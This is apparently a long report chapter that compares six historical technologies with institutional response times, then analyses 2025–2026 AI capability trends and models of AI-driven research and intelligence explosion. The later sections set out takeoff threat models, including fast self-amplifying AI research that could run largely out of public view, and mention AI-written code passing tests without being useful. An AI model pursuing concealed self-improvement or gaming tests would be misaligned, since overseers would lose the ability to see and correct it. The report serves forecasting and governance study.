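Of the six cases, powered flight had the slowest institutional response and the worst safety record. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903. The first passenger death was in September 1908, when a propeller broke during a demonstration for the US Army. Accidents became frequent in the exhibition flying of 1910 to 1916 and again in the 1920s, when barnstormers toured the country selling rides and performing stunts. Connecticut passed an aviation law in 1911, but the federal Air Commerce Act did not become law until 20 May 1926, more than 22 years after the first flight.

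Some Americans distrusted federal interference in aviation, and others wanted to leave regulation to the states. The American delay had little to do with the difficulty of writing the rules, since Britain introduced general regulation in 1920 and the Soviet Union in 1921. The aviation industry wanted the public to feel safe and urged President Coolidge to act. He appointed a board to settle the question, and it favoured federal regulation.

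It would have been odd in 1904 to regulate a machine that flew a few hundred feet, so a fairer starting date is August 1908, when Wilbur Wright began flying before large crowds in France. The first passenger died a month later, too soon for any legislature to have acted. Federal safety law did not address the danger for nearly 18 years, even though anyone could see it at a county fair. Flight came too fast on both standards from either date, although "too fast" is a strange description of something that took two decades.

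In military aviation, by contrast, a rule existed before the capability but expired just as the capability arrived. At The Hague in 1899, four years before the first aeroplane flew, governments agreed to ban dropping explosives from balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature". The ban lapsed in 1905, five years after it took effect. When diplomats renewed it in 1907, several great powers did not sign, and in the First World War aircraft bombed cities.

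### Two voluntary halts in biology

In 1973 biologists showed that they could join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. By spring 1974 the Stanford biologist Paul Berg and a few colleagues were worried that someone might put genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance into common microbes. They published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments. In February 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar, in California, extended the halt and matched types of experiment to levels of laboratory containment. The US government turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976, roughly three years after the first experiments. None of the feared accidents happened. This is the only one of the six cases that meets both standards.

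Aidinoff and Kaiser dispute scientists' frequent claim that Asilomar proves researchers can govern themselves. Almost everyone at the meeting was a life scientist, and the guidelines that followed covered only work funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). On the evening the government announced the guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do such research at all. A review board with members from outside the universities met twice a week through the autumn. If it failed, the alternative was a complete ban. In February 1977 the city adopted an ordinance that went further than the federal rules, requiring regular inspections and a local biohazards committee. Many biotechnology companies then came to Cambridge.

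The scientists did not act alone, but they started the process, and about two years after their letter the government issued rules that drew heavily on their recommendations. The episode shows that a fast response was possible, but it can't show that one was necessary. No outbreak occurred, perhaps because the controls worked, but the danger may also have been small from the start, in which case the halt mainly delayed useful research.

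Conditions were also favourable. Few laboratories could do the work, and nobody was selling a product yet. Most American researchers depended on one funder, which could attach rules to its grants without waiting for Congress.

Forty years later, biologists tried the same approach with the editing of human embryos. In June 2012 researchers showed how to use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place, which made gene editing much cheaper and easier. In April 2015 a Chinese team published the first experiments in editing human embryos, using embryos that could not result in a live birth. That December the organising committee of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed to it. The biologist David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's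 letter in 1974, chaired the committee.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited this, but they carried no serious penalty. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in March 2021, more than two years after the births.

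Several American scientists had known of He's plans but had not made them public, and no warning reached anyone with the power to stop him. The summit's statement may well have restrained other researchers, so the case meets the loose standard but not the strict one, at least in China.

Years before CRISPR existed, British law already barred doctors from implanting an embryo with altered nuclear DNA, and a 1997 European convention prohibited heritable changes to the genome in the countries that ratified it. These rules covered CRISPR because they banned a result, whatever technique produced it. The military analyst Paul Scharre sees the same pattern in weapons bans, in an extract in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, applies to lasers designed to blind people, whatever their power.

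The two halts differed most in how much damage one person could do by ignoring them. A single laboratory that broke the 1974 halt would probably have done no harm, but one scientist was enough to defeat the purpose of the 2015 statement. Szilard had faced the same problem in 1939, when a few physicists who kept publishing could undo everyone else's restraint.

### Half an hour on the stock market

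On 6 May 2010, twelve years after high-speed trading became possible, American share prices plunged in what is known as the Flash Crash. It was over in roughly half an hour. Shares of some large companies sold for a cent each before prices mostly recovered. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

No official could have studied the problem and acted within those minutes, so only rules already in place could help. After the crash of October 1987, the stock exchanges had agreed to halt all trading if the market fell far enough, but in 2010 a halt required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, which fell a little over 9%. The Chicago exchange that trades stock index futures had a better rule. Its computers paused trading automatically for five seconds when they detected that orders were about to set off a cascade of further sales. Futures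 prices steadied after the pause and began to rise, although many individual shares kept falling for some minutes.

The Securities and Exchange Commission extended trading halts to individual shares within 35 days and later improved them. It also lowered the first market-wide trigger to a 7% fall, and in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, trading stopped on four days without a repeat of the chaos. But in August 2015, more than a thousand halts in one morning had made many funds harder to price, and the rules needed further repair.

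Because of the futures exchange, automated trading did not arrive too fast by the loose standard, but it missed the strict standard by 35 days. The strict verdict is a little harsh, because most of the losses were reversible and the regulator learned from them with little lasting harm. If the first failure had been permanent, a response 35 days late would have been useless.

### Counting the cases that came too fast

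The table compares the six cases. The institution is the US federal government for flight and the Chinese government for embryo editing.

| Case | First signal | First serious harm or threat | First response | First binding control | Too fast (loose) | Too fast (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Dec 1938 | Aug 1945 | Apr 1939 | Aug 1946 (US law), Mar 1970 (treaty) | No | Yes |
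| Intercontinental missiles | Sept 1944 (V-2) or Aug 1957 (R-7) | About 1960 | 1955 | May 1972 | No | Yes |
| Powered flight | Dec 1903 or Aug 1908 | Sept 1908 | 1911 (state law) | May 1926 | Yes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | None | July 1974 | June 1976 | No | No |
| Automated trading | 1998 | May 2010 | Before May 2010 | June 2010 | No | Yes |
| Embryo editing | June 2012 | Nov 2018 | Dec 2015 | Mar 2021 | No | Yes |

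One of the six came too fast by the loose standard, and five did by the strict one. Both counts depend on choices on which reasonable people could differ. If building the same weapon does not count as a response, nuclear weapons and missiles also came too fast by the loose standard, which raises that count to three. If we consider Britain instead of China, embryo editing passes the strict test. If we also count only an actual attack as harm, missiles pass too, and the strict count falls to three.

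Six cases are too few to establish a failure rate. Even if they were a random sample of fast-moving technologies, five failures out of six would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate anywhere between 36% and more than 99%. The sample is also far from random. People remember these cases because something dramatic happened, and they rarely write histories of technologies that a competent agency dealt with quietly and early.

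Fast responses to dangers that turn out to be imaginary are also missing. *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* (Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, 2009) describes one that nearly happened. In 2006 dozens of Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom cleaner called "Magic Nano", and activists demanded an immediate worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. The German government then announced that the product contained no nanotechnology.

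The cases are more useful for showing how responses fail than how often they fail. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend this approach for their own case, which they treat as a single observation because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They look for lessons in how officials formed beliefs and used information.

### Jumps or slow institutions?

One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether an institution working at normal speed from the first signal would have acted in time in each of the five strict failures. An American law and its implementing rule together take about four and a half years, by the crude figures given earlier, and a treaty takes about a decade.

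Automated trading is the clearest case in which institutions had enough time to react. Twelve years was enough to pass two laws and write their rules, and the regulator could have acted without a new law. China had more than six years between the arrival of CRISPR and the birth of the twins, and it only had to add a penalty to an existing prohibition. In both cases, the institution's slowness is enough to explain the failure, without a capability jump. CRISPR may well have been a jump in how easily people could edit genes, but that matters little because China had more time than it needed.

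Flight is harder to place because its first signal is debatable. Whichever signal one chooses, flight's one jump, the Atlantic crossing of 1919, had no visible effect on the regulation of American aviation. Flying became more dangerous gradually as more people flew, and Congress did not intervene for almost two decades. Marchant and colleagues observe that Congress tends to revisit a subject only in the rare moments when circumstances align, which describes 1926 rather well.

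The missile falls somewhere in between. Governments had about fifteen years counting from the V-2, enough for a treaty at the normal pace, but between two and three counting from the R-7. For most of that time, however, the Soviet Union and the United States were not trying to agree on limits. Each wanted the missile more than it feared the other's, so an earlier signal would probably have led them to build missiles sooner.

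Only the atomic bomb fits the idea of a technology that arrived too fast for institutions to react. Six years and eight months was long enough to pass a normal law but not to conclude a normal treaty, and most of that time fell during a world war. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice that of TNT, and nobody could prepare for a 4,500-fold increase by improving the arrangements for the previous weapon. Secrecy then took away much of the remaining time, because legislators did not know there was anything to debate.

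Slow institutions explain three of the five failures, a capability jump explains one, and the missile fits either explanation. With so few cases the ratio means little, but the pattern agrees with the sorting of the ten jumps, most of which caused no government any trouble. An earlier warning would have done little in the three slow cases. Regulators already knew that computers were trading shares, American officials knew that barnstormers were crashing, and China had banned pregnancies from edited embryos fifteen years before the first one.

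## How fast AI capabilities have moved

None of the famous AI advances that AI Impacts checked was ten years ahead of its trend. The ratings of the best chess programs rose fairly regularly from 1984 to 2018, and the most notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of progress. AI Impacts also examined AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and led much of the field to change its methods. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% to 25.8% the year before, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4%. That put AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend, though the trend was based on only two earlier results.

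### Abilities that seemed to appear from nowhere

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring caused most of the suddenness. Suppose a model gets each symbol of a ten-symbol answer right with probability *p*. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is *p*^10, which rises from 11% to 35% to 90% as *p* rises from 80% to 90% to 99%. When they scored the same models with partial credit, performance improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large set of tests appeared under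 two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

This is a good argument against mysterious leaps inside the models, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to deal with the results. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so users see a sudden change when a model starts getting every digit right, even though an observer who tracked partial credit could have seen it coming. Both papers plot ability against model size instead of date, so neither shows how many years the change took.

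### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by how long the same work takes people. It pays specialists to attempt software tasks as quickly as they can, has a model try each task six times, and fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than an experienced employee.

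*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon method, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later models improved faster, and *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months.

In February 2026, ten months after o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. That is 2.7 doublings, which would have taken 19 months at the old pace, so Opus 4.6 was about nine months ahead of trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the lead could be anywhere from under a month to a little over two years. The comparison with o3 is also uncertain because METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements.

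The interval is so wide because few of the test's tasks were still hard enough. Only 19 had an estimated length of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A jump from 20 hours to 200 would have been hard to distinguish from progress that followed the trend.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of METR's tests in November, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

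Even a perfect test would be unlikely to show a jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate, because time horizons, like transistor counts, grow so quickly. At one doubling every seven months, a five-hour horizon would have to jump to about 360 working years for one person. If horizons instead began doubling twice as fast, they would gain one year on the old trend each year and reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold after a decade.

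### One score from many tests

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data from this index and three other measures, then checked which curve best predicted the later data.

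Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics score. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. If that pace has held since they arrived in autumn 2024, the index was 2 to 4.5 years ahead of its old trend by December 2026, not counting the initial gain.

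Progress on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

Part of the acceleration may come from increased spending on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises on problems and its developer rewards good answers. Reasoning models depend on this stage. Developers at first spent little on it, so they could increase the amount very quickly. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this spending had caught up with the rest of the training budget.

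A second acceleration may already have happened at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that the company's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Each year at double speed puts the company a year further ahead of its earlier trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

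The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more ordinary explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection of comments begun that year. OpenAI's score started rising about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so each company may have sped up once, when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. The industry as a whole is not moving at four times its original pace, as it would be if the two accelerations had compounded. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a new cause, and it makes Anthropic's acceleration weak evidence that the industry's pace will double again.

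### Seven times faster at predicting text

The sharpest break in any general measure is in pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text in the first stage of its training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over a long text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11, so lower is better.

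In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on its own program code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from prediction and that most other techniques only harness it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, which show loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

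By early December, the faster rate had lasted about ten months:

- Fall in loss: 0.156 × 10/12 = 0.130
- Time needed at the old rate: 0.130 / 0.022 = 5.9 years
- Lead over the old trend: 5.9 − 0.8 = 5.1 years

The growth rate has changed, but the lead is only about half the ten years that AI Impacts requires before it reports a jump. The lead is growing by about six years per year, and if the new rate holds, it will reach that threshold around October 2027.

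The old trend was unusually flat, which makes the lead look larger. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025 that scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. Some of the recent fall in loss therefore only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached.

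The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. An OpenAI executive described a model from about March 2026 in much the same terms, which fits the timing. If so, part of the five-year lead comes from a backlog that OpenAI can clear only once, and progress should slow afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text was short. The company also changed how its models split text into units after GPT-4, which can shift the score.

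Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an imperfect guide to what a finished model can do, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In 2026 the mismatch went the other way, when loss broke from its trend but the Epoch index and a similar one from METR did not. METR's tentative explanation, described in Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until the indices break from their trends too, five years is better read as a lead in one ingredient of AI than in AI as a whole.

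### Three decades of mathematics in six months

The lead is far larger in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (2026), ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. At the average rate of those years, resolving 32 problems would have taken more than 34 years instead of half a year, so the field is at least 33 years ahead of that pace.

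The figure depends on the baseline. The best single year before 2026 had four solutions. At that rate, 32 solutions would take eight years, which cuts the lead to seven and a half years, below AI Impacts' threshold. Ranking problems by mentions may also understate the old rate, since problems that stay open longer have more time to collect mentions. But 32 solutions in six months is unusual against any reasonable baseline. The pace can't last on this list, because the other 68 problems would run out in about thirteen months.

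On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews them. By OpenAI's own count, the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Only 42% come with a complete proof that a computer has checked, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. One of the papers concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function linked to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians already knew that these zeros lay within a strip around the line, and the paper ruled out a quarter of that strip. On 20 November, 45 days after the release, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis.

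### Why the measures disagree

The table compares the leads and projects them forward.

| Measure | Pace compared with the old trend | Lead | When the lead reaches ten years at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | About 2 times since 2025 | 9 months (February 2026) | About 2035 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2 to 3 times since autumn 2024 | 2 to 4.5 years | 2029 to 2034 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7 times since February 2026 | 5 years | October 2027 |
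| Top 100 mathematical problems | More than 60 times since mid-2026 | More than 33 years | Already passed |

Five years ago AI systems struggled with word problems from primary school. By the middle of 2025, they were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. None of this progress raised the count of open problems solved by AI, because people had already solved every problem the models could do. Similarly, aircraft could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range. Once the models passed the best human efforts on some problems, years of earlier gains showed up in the count at once.

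Epoch's mathematics score rests on a formula that shows how abrupt this can be. A model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty *b* with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *a* sets how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. In the invented example below, ability rises by exactly one unit a year, and there are 4,000 open problems with *a* = 2 and *b* = 10.

| Year | Ability | Chance of solving a given problem | Problems within reach |
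|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.2% | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.8% | 72 |
| 2 | 9 | 12% | 477 |
| 3 | 10 | 50% | 2,000 |
| 4 | 11 | 88% | 3,523 |

Between year 0 and year 1 the count rises by 62. At that rate, going from 72 to 2,000 would take 31 years, but it takes two. The count ends up 29 years ahead of trend, even though ability rises at a constant rate throughout. Real problems vary much more in difficulty, which would spread the rise over a longer period, and real ability may well have sped up too. Still, one field can be far ahead of trend when general ability is only slightly ahead.

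Cheap attempts make the rise in solutions more sudden. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, a success rate of 9%. That rate would be too low for a mathematician who spent a year on each problem. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost about the same, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, though the Riemann paper took more than the standard procedure. Some of the sudden rise therefore reflects a company's decision to attempt thousands of problems at once, much as transatlantic messages sped up when Cyrus Field raised the money for a cable.

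Counterexamples make up only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results, so the threshold doesn't seem to be limited to searching for them. For the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder puts the share of counterexamples at a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Mathematics is also the field where one would most expect a jump, because computers can check proofs, which lets developers reward correct ones automatically during training. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up come mostly from mathematics and programming, and that AI may not have improved as quickly at tasks without automatic checks. Passing an automatic check also doesn't guarantee that the work is useful. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard test.

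People discuss the mathematical count because it is dramatic, as they did with most of AI Impacts' cases. Nobody has published a similar count for a hundred fields picked at random, and most fields would presumably show much smaller leads. An agency responsible for one hazard would learn more from AI models' success rate on the specific task that worries it, including partial successes, than from any general measure.

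### What forecasters expected

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI progress and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Cotra gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20. On 5 March, seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Going from five hours to 100 takes 4.3 doublings, or two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

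Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) described having seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes. Horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but there had been no very large jump. A model with a measured horizon above eight hours appeared about six months later than in the fast scenario.

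The pace in late 2026 surprised even people known for expecting rapid progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the part of Anthropic's acceleration that METR attributes to AI "very unexpected". They estimate that it is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their own scenario of extremely fast development. In August, the most bullish of them gave even odds that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027.

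Overall trends are easier to forecast than the capabilities of a particular model. Because of emergence, a developer can predict its next model's loss fairly well and still not know which tasks that model will be the first to complete. When OpenAI published its models' losses, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

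Mathematicians appear to have been taken almost completely by surprise. Tim Santens, one of more than a hundred contributors to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of October's Riemann result as "complete science fiction". Such reactions are weaker evidence than Cotra's numbers, because few of these mathematicians had written down a forecast beforehand, and people who weren't surprised had less reason to write in. Epoch AI had reported in April that progress in mathematics was speeding up, which gave its readers six months' notice but no indication of which problems would be solved or when.

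## Whether AI research by AI could make progress abrupt

Most of the record of AI progress comes from years when people did nearly all the research, but that is changing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. If AI takes over the rest of the research, every improvement in AI will speed up the search for the next one. This feedback loop could compress many years of progress into one and give institutions less warning. Whether it does depends mainly on how quickly the remaining problems get harder and how much computing power the research needs.

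### Two definitions of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the speed of an AI takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in virtually every field. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give his three speeds in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

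Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead defines takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary, because doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

A takeoff can be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. Suppose AI below human level spreads through the economy from 2030, and output doubles by 2034. In 2035 a system reaches human level, and it becomes superintelligent three days later. The reverse is also possible. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030, but safety rules keep it out of most workplaces and superintelligence takes until 2055. Output grows by 3% a year until governments lift the rules, and then doubles within twelve months.

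An institution that relies on economic statistics would get years of warning in the first future and almost none in the second. Sarma and colleagues note that some people worry most about fast progress inside laboratories combined with slow use outside them, because outsiders would see little until a company decided to release something.

### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the argument from apes

The best-known dispute about takeoff is between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thinks a single project's AI could improve so rapidly that it leaves the rest of the world behind. Christiano replies that AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, before it can do so dramatically. He expects companies to put each version to use, so weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time any system far exceeds human abilities.

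People on Christiano's side add that in a big field, investors notice a new method and spend heavily on it while it is still worse than the old one, so observers can watch it catch up. Observers can do this only if the method is public. If a company develops a method privately, the company may see steady progress while everyone else sees a jump.

So far, events fit Christiano's view that AI would speed up research before it could do all of it, since it already does the first and can't yet do the second. They fit less well with his view that this progress would be visible. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use their research systems internally, so a lot of automation could happen out of public view.

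Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that an intelligence explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds", drawing on chess programs, economic growth and human evolution, as Davidson and Houlden (2025) recount in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The evolutionary argument is that humans are much more successful than other apes despite the small evolutionary distance between them, so a small improvement in AI might have a similarly large effect.

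AI Impacts replied in a 2018 review that evolution was not selecting for the things humans are unusually good at, such as physics. It was selecting for short-term physical and social success. A process that aimed at physics might have produced mediocre physicists with chimpanzee-sized brains long before it produced good ones. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. These are good replies, because AI developers do aim at the skills they want. The same review answers several other arguments for a jump:

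| Argument for a jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|
| Intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, so finding it would bring most of the gain at once. | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare. |
| Once one human-level system exists, its developer can quickly run a huge number of copies. | The copies replace slightly worse software that was already running in huge numbers. |
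| To replace a person, a system must be good enough at every part of the job, so it will be far better than people at some parts. | People already use machines for those parts. Drivers navigate by computer, for example. |
| A wholly new kind of system may start at a high level. | If its new ability mattered, it would show up in some broader measure that people had already been improving, such as profit. |

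The reply about copies has a gap. Suppose one model can do 95% of a researcher's job but needs a person for the rest. The number of people then limits how much research its copies can do. A slightly better model that can do the whole job removes that limit, so the amount of research can jump even though the model has barely changed. Aircraft took over the Atlantic record by crossing a similar threshold.

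AI Impacts concluded that jumps near human-level AI were about as unlikely as jumps in other technologies. It said it would raise its estimate if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure that people had already worked to improve. The 2026 count of solved mathematical problems meets both conditions, at least compared with the average pace since 1992.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume there will be no large jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. They set no limit on progress per calendar year, and find it plausible that automated research will speed itself up and leave very little time to react. Gradual progress relative to inputs helps a developer, who can test safety measures on each model before building the next. It helps a parliament much less, because if the inputs grow ten times as fast, small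 steps that would have taken five years take six months.

### How the feedback loop works

AI Impacts objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion on the general ground that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast or far enough to dominate the world. It allowed that quantitative models might show AI to be an exception, and researchers have since built several such models. Most focus on software, because a company can use better software almost immediately, while better chips usually take years to manufacture.

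Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured for example by how little computing power it needs to reach a given ability, and let *E* be the amount of research effort. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation for the speed at which software improves:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ (lambda) is the return to more research effort. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves.

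Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good is like having twice as many researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting for *E* and dividing both sides by *A* gives:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

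| λ − β | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 weeks | 23 months | 25 months |
| 0.1 | 3 months | 45 months | 7.5 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 5 years | Endless |
| −0.2 | 21 months | 10 years | Endless |

In the top row, all the doublings after the first take only another 19 months combined. At that point the formula gives infinitely good software, just as the hyperbola for naval tonnage gave infinite tonnage in 1869. Real software has limits, so the formula must fail before then, but software could improve a great deal first.

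The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. The bottom row is a counterexample, in which AI does all the research but progress slows because problems get harder faster than the AI improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes full automation from self-sustaining acceleration, which continues with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

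*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that higher research productivity can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. In the equation, a larger *c* shortens every doubling by the same proportion, while λ − β determines whether the doublings keep getting shorter. A government could therefore face very fast progress even if that progress never became self-amplifying.

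### How strong the loop would be

Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take five weeks.

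They also estimate the size of the automated workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the short units in which models read and write text) a day, and a model uses around 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research. That is enough for 20 million automated researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

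The λ value of 1.40 looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but researchers who work in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. With that value and the same ratio of λ to β, λ − β falls to 0.17, and progress takes about three years to become ten times as fast.

Researchers usually summarize the loop's strength with that ratio, λ divided by β, which they call *r*. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. The 90% intervals for the three research areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so the first two include values at which progress would fade. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from better hardware. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements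 that developers make after the first stage of training.

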